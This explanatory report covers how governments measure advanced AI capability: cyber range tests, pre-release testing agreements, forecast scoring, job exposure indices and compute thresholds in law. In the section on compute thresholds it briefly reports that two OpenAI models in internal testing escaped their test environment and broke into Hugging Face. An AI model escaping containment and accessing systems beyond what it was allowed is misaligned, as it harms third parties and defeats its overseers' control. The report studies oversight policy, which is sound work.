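# How governments measure the capabilities of advanced AI, and how often they are wrong

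## What governments need to know about AI capability, and who measures it

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI systems, reported that two models from the American company OpenAI had broken into Zero Energy, the hardest simulated computer network it had built for such tests. Both models had their safeguards against hacking switched off, and both succeeded in every completed run of the first round of testing, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

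Governments have done this kind of work for only a few years. Britain set up AISI after hosting the first international AI safety summit in 2023, and other countries have since built teams of their own. These teams study frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. They try to measure capability, which is what a model can do with good prompts, suitable tools and enough computing time, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Security officials worry mainly about dangerous capabilities, those that could contribute to large-scale harm, chiefly through cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Economic ministries want to know how much paid work the same models can do. Besides simulating attacks, governments rate job tasks, compare models on fixed sets of problems, measure the computing power used to train a model, run laboratory trials, survey experts and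 ask their intelligence services for threat assessments.

### Four questions that run together

A wave of AI break-ins may be coming, but that conclusion requires answers to four questions. A test like the one on Zero Energy directly addresses only one of them, which is what a model can do now. This is the easiest of the four to answer, because the model exists and testers can run it again. Even so, the answer holds only under stated conditions. AISI points out that its result does not describe the models as the public gets them, with safeguards working.

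No test can settle what later models will do, or when. Those questions call for forecasts, which are easy to confuse with measurements because they rely on them. In the summer of 2026, for instance, AISI measured the gap between open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the closed models that companies keep on their own servers. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Someone who infers from this that a downloadable model will break into Zero Energy during 2027 is making a forecast, which assumes that the gap will stay roughly the same. There is some reason to doubt that assumption, because in the same comparison the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

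Whether people will use a capability to do harm depends on factors that no model test measures: who has access, what it costs, how much skill it still takes, how likely offenders are to get caught, and whether an easier method exists. A criminal who can buy stolen passwords may not need an AI that can break into systems on its own. Evidence on these factors comes from police, intelligence services and records of actual use. AISI has also done some of this work, including an analysis of 177,000 tools that AI agents use, intended to show what tasks those agents perform.

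The harm itself depends heavily on the victims. The same computer break-in might disrupt a company with backups for an afternoon and close one without them for a month.

A finding that a model cannot do something supports a stronger conclusion about harm than a finding that it can. If a model cannot do something even with expert help, nobody can use that model to do it, which rules out one route to harm. In November 2024 AISI published a template for arguments of this form, which a developer could use to show that a system has no offensive cyber capability. A finding that the model does have the ability rules out that argument but leaves the later questions in this chain open. The Zero Energy result therefore removed a reason for thinking two models safe, but it gave no estimate of how many attacks to expect.

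### What each decision needs

Officials need the least information to issue a public warning. After the Zero Energy result, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on cyber defence, said that they must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). To give such advice, officials need to know that the capability exists and roughly when attackers could get it. The advice would be much the same if the break-in had taken fifty hours instead of five. A mistaken warning also does little harm, at least the first few times.

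To limit a model's release, governments need much more exact knowledge of that particular model, and they need it before the public has access. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the US government was dictating which companies could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials making these decisions need to know how a model performs with and without its safeguards. They also need an estimate of uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with the model than with ordinary resources such as the internet. A model may score well on a test of dangerous knowledge by repeating information found in any library, which would give an attacker nothing new.

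An export ban on advanced chips mostly affects models that a rival has not trained yet. A government considering one has to know how far behind the rival is, whether a shortage of computing power is holding it back, and whether that will still be true in a few years. Capability tests help answer the first question. In July 2026, for example, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed US models in cyber capability. That result covers one kind of task and doesn't explain the gap. The government would need other evidence for the explanation, which the case for a chip ban depends on.

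Labour policy depends on how employers use AI. A model may be able to draft contracts for years before law firms change how many people they hire, and higher productivity can lead to fewer staff or to more contracts. In February 2026, AISI and the British government's Future of Work Unit published a pilot study of how much AI raises workers' productivity on common tasks. This is more relevant to labour policy than a test of the model alone, but ministers also need figures on adoption, pay and employment by occupation, tracked over years.

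### The measuring bodies

AISI is part of the UK's science and technology ministry and was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. Its director wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that it had tested more than 30 models (Beaumont, 2025). The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) states in general terms that the findings inform policy, help companies decide how to deploy their models, and go to national security partners. It names no result that would oblige the government to act.

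Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them of unreleased models, Tom's Hardware reported. The British figure counts models rather than assessments, so the two figures do not show which body has done more. By October the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The centre also works on methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced draft guidance on measuring uplift and invited comments until February 2027.

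The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, rates AI systems against human abilities and compares how AI affects work across its members.

National statistics agencies track jobs, wages, output and the number of firms that say they use AI. They measure the use of AI and its consequences, usually months after the fact, and do not test models. Intelligence agencies produce threat assessments, which combine evidence about capability with judgments about what hostile states and criminals intend. The NCSC, part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, produces these assessments for cyberattacks.

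The national AI institutes also have a common forum, which took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in 2025. It met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on shared testing practices.

### How they get to see the models

A closed model sits on its developer's computers, so a government that wants to test it before release needs the developer's consent. In Britain and the United States, developers give that consent through voluntary agreements. CAISI signed its first ones, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. For Britain, Beaumont lists agreements with Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and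 the Canadian company Cohere, and AISI added one with Microsoft in May 2026.

The American agreements cover testing before and after release. Developers may also hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). This matters for the quality of the measurement because when a model refuses a request, the tester learns how well the refusal works but may learn nothing about whether the model could have complied.

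Not every major US frontier developer took part in the May agreements, although Tom's Hardware concluded that they all did. Seven weeks after the agreements came out, the administration was still pressing Meta to submit its models for voluntary review, according to Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026). In September, Meta signed a broader set of voluntary safety commitments, the White House accord, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The signatories have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of 2026, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The separate US framework for testing models is also voluntary, and the White House had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*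 (2026).

Access that depends on consent can disappear quickly, and governments as well as developers can withdraw it. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their latest models from AISI, as Koopman (2026) reported in *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported the reversal less than three weeks later. If the request had stood, Britain would have lost its main way of measuring American models before release, for reasons unrelated to the models. The American centre has an independence problem. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported a plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House, and PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) later described staff informally reporting to a White House office.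 Neither report describes any altered result, but the concern is that the people who measure the models would work very closely with people who want a particular answer.

Governments can evaluate models without the developer's consent in two cases. The EU's AI Act gives the AI Office legal power to demand information from developers and to evaluate their models itself. Testing bodies can also download open-weight models without an agreement, but by then so can anyone who might misuse them.

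A testing body sees only the models that developers show it, when they choose to show them, so the absence of a warning about any other model is very weak evidence that the model is harmless.

### Kinds of error, and how to score them

A miss is a real capability or event that a measurement or forecast failed to signal, and a false alarm is a signal of one that doesn't exist or happen. For any given test, officials who sound the alarm at a lower score will have fewer misses but more false alarms. The right threshold therefore depends on which error does more harm, and it may be different for a public warning than for a ban.

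Forecasts can also be wrong about level or timing. An analyst who predicted in April 2026 that the best models would get halfway through a network like Zero Energy by December would have made an error of level, because the date was right but the figure was too low. An analyst who predicted a complete break-in, but not until 2028, would have made an error of timing. When a capability is growing quickly, these are nearly the same mistake. If it doubles every four months, a forecast that is four times too low is also eight months late.

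Some claims are too vague to score. "AI will transform the threat in the coming years" has no date or threshold, so no event could count against it. British intelligence assessors partly address this with a scale that ties words to numbers, where "likely" means a chance of roughly 55 to 75 percent. The author still has to supply a date and a clear description of the event.

For claims that can be scored, the simplest measure is the hit rate, the share of predictions that came true. It works without probabilities, which most official predictions do not give. But it rewards forecasters who predict only safe things, and it ignores events they failed to predict, so an agency can have a perfect hit rate even if it never mentioned the event that mattered most.

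When forecasters do state probabilities, their calibration can be measured. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, summarizes a forecaster's whole record in one number. It is the average squared difference between the probability given to each event, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who answers 50 percent to everything gets 0.25.

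Suppose three agencies each give the chance that AI models will reach five milestones within a year, and the models reach four of them.

| Agency | Chance it gave each of the four milestones that models reached | Chance it gave the fifth | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 0.16 |
| B | 99% | 99% | 0.20 |
| C | 90% | 40% | 0.04 |

Agency A's Brier score is (4 × 0.2² + 0.8²) / 5 = (0.16 + 0.64) / 5 = 0.16. If any forecast above 50 percent counts as a prediction that the milestone will be reached, A and B have the same hit rate, four out of five. Their Brier scores differ because B was nearly certain that the missed milestone would be reached. A is perfectly calibrated, since it said 80 percent and 80 percent happened, but it didn't indicate which milestone was doubtful. C did, and it scores far better than A. Its calibration is worse than A's, since the events it gave 90 percent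 all happened.

Five forecasts are far too few to judge a forecaster by. Brier scores are also hard to compare between forecasters who answered different questions, because some questions are easier than others. For example, an agency that forecasts only whether next year's models will beat this year's can get an excellent score without telling a minister anything useful.

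## Rating which job tasks AI can do

Most official figures on AI and jobs come from ratings of job tasks rather than tests of AI models. Researchers list the tasks in each occupation, then have people or a model judge which ones AI could do or speed up substantially. The share of tasks that qualify is called the occupation's exposure. The method is inexpensive and covers a whole economy at once, and most headlines about the percentage of jobs at risk are based on it.

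### From a task list to a workforce

Studies usually start with O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of what people in each occupation do. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which became the most widely cited exposure study, used a version with 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks. One listed task for acute care nurses is to set up and monitor equipment such as ventilators, and one for online merchants is to email customers when an order ships.

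Raters put each task in one of three classes. A task is directly exposed (E1) if someone with a chatbot could do it in half the time or less without loss of quality. It goes in the second class (E2) if a chatbot alone would not save that much time but software built on the same model could. Everything else is unexposed (E0). An E1 task scores 1 and an E0 task scores 0. An E2 task scores 0, ½ or 1, depending on how much credit the researchers want to give to software that may not exist yet. Tasks that O\*NET calls core get twice the weight of supplemental ones, and the occupation's exposure is the weighted average:

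exposure = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where s is a task's score and w its weight. Here is the calculation for an invented occupation, a lettings assistant who helps landlords rent out flats.

| Task | Class | Weight | Weight × score if E2 = 0 | If E2 = ½ | If E2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write advertisements | E1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Check applicants' references | E2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
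| Show flats to applicants | E0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Schedule repairs | E2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Inspect flats when tenants leave | E0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Exposure (total ÷ 8) | | | 25% | 44% | 63% |

Researchers calculate a workforce's average exposure by weighting each occupation by the number of people in it. If a town has 300 lettings assistants and 700 roofers, and every roofing task is E0, average exposure at the middle setting is 300 × 44% / 1,000, or about 13 percent. More often, reports count the workers who pass some threshold, such as having at least half their tasks exposed. In this town, the share who pass that threshold is zero at the middle setting and 30 percent at the highest.

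The real data show the same jump. Based on the human raters' labels, the share of US workers with more than half their tasks exposed is 3 percent if E2 tasks are not counted, 19 percent if they count half and 49 percent if they count in full. The 19 percent became the standard figure, along with the finding that 80 percent of workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed.

The labels are less reliable than such figures suggest. The human raters were the authors and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, so they knew language models well but knew much less about most of the jobs. Eloundou and colleagues also had an early version of GPT-4 rate the tasks. GPT-4 and the humans agreed 81 percent of the time on whether a task was directly exposed, but each gave that label to only about 15 percent of tasks. Two raters who assigned the label at random at that rate would agree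 about 75 percent of the time. Agreement was higher for whole occupations, where errors on single tasks partly cancel out.

### What each index counts

The current run of such studies began with *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), which estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of computerisation. At a workshop in Oxford, machine-learning researchers labelled whole occupations as automatable or not, and Frey and Osborne kept the 70 labels that the researchers were most confident about. They then trained a statistical classifier to predict those labels from nine O\*NET attributes, including manual dexterity, originality and social perceptiveness, and used it to estimate the probability of computerisation for each of the other 632 occupations.

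An index that Felten, Raj and Seamans first published in 2018 uses human abilities in place of tasks, so nobody judges whether AI can do any particular piece of work. *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, describes the method. Experts assessed progress in AI applications such as image recognition and language modelling. Crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk rated how closely each application relates to abilities such as oral comprehension or arm–hand steadiness. An occupation scores high if AI applications overlap with the abilities it needs most. The OECD's AI capability indicators, by contrast, rate AI systems directly.

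The ILO built its own index with workers as raters. For *Generative AI and jobs*, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) collected 52,558 ratings from 1,640 workers on tasks drawn from a Polish list of 29,753. They compared the ratings with experts' views in Delphi rounds, in which respondents see the group's answers and may revise their own. They then used AI to score more tasks. The index sorts exposed occupations into four bands. Párraga Pérez (2025), summarising the index in *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure*, reports that about a quarter of the world's workers are in one of the bands but only 3.3 percent are in the top one. The share in any of the four bands ranges from 11 percent of employment in low-income countries to 34 percent in high-income ones, according to eTrade for all, a UN-led trade initiative.

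Such choices can reverse whether AI appears to threaten low-paid or well-paid work. The ILO brief gives the correlation between exposure and US wages as −0.56 for Frey and Osborne's 2013 scores, 0.42 for Eloundou and colleagues' and 0.54 for Felten and colleagues'. A ministry that planned retraining from the 2013 scores would spend the money on low-paid routine jobs, while one that used the Felten index would focus on analysts, managers and teachers. Part of the reversal comes from changes in technology, since the Oxford experts were rating machines that could not write an essay. The rest comes from differences in method, but the correlations don't show how much each contributed.

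The choice of rater also matters, at least with some rubrics. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication in which Yin and colleagues gave the exact 2023 rubric to three recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest. The models' scores differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) found much closer agreement using a different rubric, about whether AI could learn a task through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Three models produced average occupation scores of 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1. So models can agree under some rubrics, but their scores could still be wrong, because models trained on similar text may well make the same mistakes.

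### How 47 percent became 9

The OECD commissioned the best-known reply to Frey and Osborne, *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016). It estimated that 9 percent of US jobs were at high risk. Both studies call a job high-risk if its probability of automation is at least about 70 percent, so the definition does not explain the gap between their estimates.

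Arntz and colleagues scored individual workers instead of whole occupations. Frey and Osborne had given every bookkeeper the same automation risk, 98 percent. But people with the same job title do different things, and only 24 percent of US bookkeeping and accounting clerks do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact, both of which are hard to automate. For retail salespeople, whom Frey and Osborne put at 92 percent, the figure is 4 percent. Arntz and colleagues used an international survey of adults' skills, in which workers report what they do, and estimated how those answers, along with factors such as education and firm size, related to the Frey and Osborne scores. They then used that relationship to predict a score for each worker. Across 21 countries, the share of workers at high risk of automation averaged 9 percent, ranging from 6 percent in Korea to 12 percent in Austria.

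Arntz and colleagues did not reassess the technology. They fitted their model to Frey and Osborne's scores, so the average worker's risk probably did not change much. But the original scores cluster near the two ends of the scale, while the new predictions bunch toward the middle. If half of a workforce scores 95 percent and the other half 5 percent, half the jobs are at high risk. If a new method keeps the average at 50 percent but gives everyone a score between 35 and 65, no job is at high risk. Some of the bunching reflects real differences between jobs with the same title, but some would occur anyway because predictions from an imperfect statistical model vary less than the scores it was fitted to. Arntz and colleagues were right that the 47 percent estimate did not account for differences between workers, but their own estimate of 9 percent is not necessarily correct.

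A later OECD working paper shows how much the share of jobs counted as vulnerable depends on the cut-off. The Economist's *A study finds nearly half of jobs are vulnerable to automation* reported that the paper gave 14 percent of jobs in 32 countries at least a 70 percent chance of being automated, and another 32 percent a chance between 50 and 70 percent. A 70 percent cut-off therefore counts 14 percent of jobs as vulnerable, while a 50 percent cut-off counts 46 percent, which is almost Frey and Osborne's number.

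These figures are too vague to score as forecasts. Frey and Osborne wrote that high-risk jobs were potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, maybe a decade or two", and did not claim that employers would automate them.

### What governments have done with the scores

In 2023 the UK Department for Education ranked industries and regions by their exposure to AI. Carrier Management (2023) reported that finance and insurance ranked as the most affected sector and London as the region where disruption was most likely.

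The latest British study, the UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (January 2026), relies on the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which uses the Felten index. It put around 70 percent of UK workers in exposed occupations, against about 60 percent in the United States. The IMF also divides exposed jobs by complementarity, an estimate of how far responsibility for other people and the consequences of mistakes will keep a human in charge. In the UK, 35 percent of workers have high exposure and high complementarity, so AI is more likely to help them than replace them. Another 32 percent have high exposure and low complementarity, and this figure is the best starting point for judging the risk of layoffs. The study cautions that indices of this kind "have not been extensively validated against real-world outcomes".

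The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) makes more modest use of the scores. According to its slides, it used first the Felten scores and then those of Eloundou and colleagues to decide which occupations its analysts should examine for effects of AI when preparing employment projections. It has since published its own *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* to accompany its projections for 2025–35. The categories do not separate jobs that AI could take over from jobs it could assist, and the agency warns against reading them as forecasts, TechInformed reported. Computer and mathematical occupations are among the most exposed on several indexes, yet BLS projects 7 percent growth for them, against nearly 4 percent for all occupations, and 35 percent growth for data scientists.

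Using the scores to choose which occupations to study is easier to defend than using them to count threatened jobs. An analyst who studies the wrong occupation loses some time, but politicians quote a wrong national total in speeches.

### Scores against recorded use and employment

The scores identify fairly well where people use AI. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) compared them with recorded use of Anthropic's Claude in 756 occupations. The 2023 scores of Eloundou and colleagues, based on labels that people assigned before most workers had tried a chatbot, had a correlation of 0.64 with use. The best new index reached 0.69. Squaring these correlations shows that the 2023 scores account for a bit over 40 percent of the variation in use between occupations, and the new index for a bit under 50 percent.

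Recorded use is also an imperfect measure of exposure. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) estimated exposure from two companies' usage data and got an average of 14.5 percent from Claude data, with occupations ranging from 5 to 62 percent, and an average of 32.7 percent from ChatGPT data, with a range of 27 to 40 percent. People in exposed jobs also use a lot of software of every kind. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) tested an index against what 5,762 workers said about their own use of AI. The link between the index and reported use shrank by about a third after the analysis controlled for the workers' use of other workplace technology.

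Evidence on how AI affects employment is conflicting. The UK assessment cites an analysis that found British job adverts fell by 38 percent between 2022 and 2025 for highly exposed occupations and by 21 percent for less exposed ones. It also cites US payroll data in which employment of early-career workers in highly exposed occupations fell by 13 percent. The IMF paper *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (Jaumotte, 2026) linked the spread of AI skills to lower employment in occupations with high exposure and low complementarity. However, the UK assessment also describes Danish research that found no measurable effect of AI adoption on earnings or hours, even for people who used AI intensively every day. British Progress' *Are we worrying about the wrong workers?* found that UK employment had risen by 5 to 10 percent in the most exposed occupations and fallen by 2 to 4 percent in the least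 exposed, which include bricklayers and street cleaners.

The timing makes it hard to blame AI for the decline in exposed jobs. US interest rates began to rise in early 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT, and hurt finance, information and professional services, where many exposed jobs are. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) bases the conclusion in its title on the scores of Eloundou and colleagues. Exposure scores don't show whether an office job is disappearing because of AI or because of a general downturn in office work. Lund and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Frank's group, in which no single score predicted unemployment risk well, but a weighted combination of several explained about 30 percent of the variation between occupations.

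The AI Security Institute's *AI and the future of work* reports a pilot study that measured worker productivity by experiment instead of relying on raters' guesses. In the study, 500 people did tasks that represented four O\*NET work activities, and a randomly chosen group had help from an AI model released in early 2025. Those with the model scored 25 percent higher on average but were not significantly faster. The largest time saving was 42 percent, for interpreting information for others. For planning and prioritising work, the model made no significant difference to speed or quality. None of the four activities reached the 50 percent time saving that the 2023 rubric requires. The sample was small and the model is now old, so these results do not overturn the ratings. But researchers can check whether AI would halve the time a task takes, and exposure studies mostly haven't done so.

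### The record of official job projections

BLS has forecast employment by occupation for decades and, unlike most forecasters, publishes reviews of its own accuracy. According to its *Occupational Projections Evaluation*, its projections for 2014–24 got the direction of change right 86 percent of the time. This is only slightly better than predicting growth for all 22 major occupational groups, which would have been right for 18 of them, or 82 percent.

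BLS was further off on the size of the change, projecting average growth of 6.5 percent when the actual figure was 12.9 percent. The agency attributes the gap to the recoveries from the Great Recession and the pandemic, since its method assumes a stable economy at full employment. A fairer test removes overall growth and measures how well BLS predicted which occupations would gain or lose share. BLS compared its projections with a naive forecast in which every occupation keeps its 2014 share of employment. For detailed occupations, the errors in BLS's projected shares added up to 19.6, against 21.1 for the naive forecast, an improvement of about 7 percent. BLS was closer for 475 occupations and the naive forecast for 345.

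Earlier reviews found a similar pattern. Veneri (1997) reported that the projections for 1995 had the right direction for all nine major groups but were too low for six of them. Rosenthal (1999), in *The quality of BLS projections*, concluded that the agency had projected broad trends fairly well but had not become more accurate over time.

Job projections from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) are least accurate when new technology is involved. Heppner (2025), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, found that BLS had historically underestimated the total change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. BLS projected 23 percent growth in the number of data scientists, but the actual growth was 553 percent. It also expected retail sales employment to hold steady, but it fell. For retail, at least, the decline was consistent with Frey and Osborne's estimate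 of a 92 percent probability of automation, although online shopping may have contributed more than automation of shop assistants' work.

### Why exposure says little about dangerous capabilities

Exposure scores can miss dangerous capabilities because they average over ordinary work, while danger depends on a model's best performance at a few rare tasks. O\*NET does not list criminal hacking as an occupation, and the nearest entries are lawful ones such as security analyst. Suppose such an occupation has 20 equally weighted tasks, one of which is to break into a client's network to find its weaknesses. If models go from never managing this to always managing it, the occupation's exposure rises by five percentage points, and the national figure does not visibly change.

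Another flaw in the rubric is that it measures whether AI would halve the time a task takes a worker who can already do it. Security officials care more about how much AI helps people who could not otherwise do the task. The rubric would miss a person who gains the ability to culture a pathogen, because that person has not saved any time.

The age of the scores matters much more for measuring the capabilities of advanced AI than for labour policy. Lund and colleagues traced studies published as late as 2026 that still use the 2023 scores, which reflect what raters thought of models from early that year. For a ministry planning college courses, three-year-old scores may still rank occupations in roughly the right order, but in cybersecurity they would describe models that attackers no longer use. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2025) built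 a score that others can extend to new models and new stages of AI. This helps keep the ratings current, but they are still judgements rather than tests of what models can do.

Ratings also depend on what the raters believe AI can do, and those beliefs can be wrong. The experts in 2013 thought AI would remain unable to do creative, social and non-routine mental work, and the ILO brief says they underestimated generative AI. Writing and analysis, which they considered safe, now rank among the most exposed tasks. The experts knew the field as well as anyone, and they were rating familiar work such as writing, which they did themselves. Raters asked about a cyberattack that no model has yet carried out would have even less basis for their answers.

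## Training compute and other stand-ins for capability in law

Exposure scores rank occupations, so they can't be used to decide which AI models a safety law should cover. Legislators want a number for each model, preferably one that developers know before they start training. California's frontier AI law makes this preference unusually explicit. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must consider every year whether the law's definitions let developers find out early that it covers them, how complicated that is to determine, and whether outsiders can check the answer.

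Capability tests do badly on these criteria because they need a finished model and their results depend on how hard the testers try. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, does better. Developers budget for it months ahead, and outsiders can estimate it if they know how many chips a company used and for how long.

### Estimating training compute

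The usual estimate for a language model is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. When the model predicts a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

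Suppose a company plans to train a model with 120 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens of text. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (1.2 × 10¹¹) × (1.4 × 10¹³) = 1.008 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. If the company cuts the text to 13.8 trillion tokens, the estimate falls to 9.94 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold. Probably no test could distinguish the two models.

Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count when calculating training compute. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, that gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Using all 671 billion in the formula would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wrongly put the model above the threshold.

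The formula covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes later, and developers have to add its compute separately, including the compute used to generate answers that receive no reward.

### The thresholds and what they trigger

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | What crossing it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notice to the European Commission, model evaluations, risk reduction, security measures, incident reports | In force |
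| US executive order of October 2023 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the Commerce Department on training plans, security and safety tests | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | A public report on each new model; a published safety framework if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | A published safety framework and incident reports from developers with revenue above $500 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |

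The EU presumes that a model above its compute threshold poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model does not pose such a risk despite the compute. The Commission can also apply the label to a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, based on criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users. The developer of a model labelled this way can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission can change the threshold through secondary legislation.

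California has no procedure for adding or removing a single model. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards a model's total training compute. A developer can therefore bring an existing model above the compute threshold by training it further. From January 2027 the state's technology department will recommend updates to the definitions, but only the legislature can adopt them. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given a state agency power over the threshold, according to ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*.

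According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), Illinois has also enacted a frontier law. A Michigan bill uses a test based on spending instead of compute. According to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, the test covers developers that spent $100 million or more over the previous year and put at least $5 million into one model.

A law's other provisions can fail to work even when a model is over the law's threshold. In July 2026 two OpenAI models still in internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident triggered none of the disclosure rules in California's SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), and OpenAI has since asked the state to cover models in training. In November the governor's office went further and recommended baseline standards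 for all AI developers. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra plans to take up the recommendations with the legislature in January (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*).

### When governments rated computers by speed

From 1991 the United States and its allies used a similar stand-in to control computer exports. They rated computers by "composite theoretical performance", measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters calculated it from the hardware's specifications, without running a program. A processor's rating was its peak operations per second multiplied by 1/3 + w/96, where w is the length in bits of the numbers it handles. A 64-bit operation therefore counted in full, and a 32-bit operation counted as two thirds of one. Further rules combined the ratings of several processors in one machine.

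Ordinary computers kept catching up with the limits. In 1996 American companies needed a licence to sell machines above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia and India. Presidents Clinton and Bush then announced these increases:

| Announced | New limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
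| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Five increases in two and a half years multiplied the export limit on computer speed by 27. In 1999, Apple's Power Mac G4 desktop computer was fast enough to fall under the export rules, so Apple advertised it with footage of tanks surrounding it.

In December 2000 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, called the controls ineffective. They applied to individual machines, so a country could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster that performed like a controlled one. The GAO also considered MTOPS an outdated measure of what a computer could do. In 2002 it criticised the administration for raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS without properly assessing what military work machines below the new limit could do.

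In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced the metric with "adjusted peak performance", which counts only floating-point operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. It weights vector processors, the kind built for scientific supercomputers, at 0.9 and other processors at 0.3. The change made it easier to separate specialised supercomputers from systems built from common chips, but buyers could still link uncontrolled machines together.

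Legislators could raise the AI thresholds as training runs grow, as they did for computers in the 1990s. That would exempt ordinary models, as it exempted desktop computers. But the AI thresholds have an additional problem because dangerous models may need less compute over time, and a higher threshold would miss more of them.

### Which models compute misclassifies

This is already happening to California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. According to company statements cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used no more than that, even counting reinforcement learning, and many used considerably less. They include some models that advanced the frontier. A reply to the post points out that "most" means the largest models could still have exceeded the threshold. If even one did, Anthropic counts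 as a frontier developer. But according to the National Law Review, developers must publish a report at release only for frontier models, so the law would not require one for models that did not exceed the threshold.

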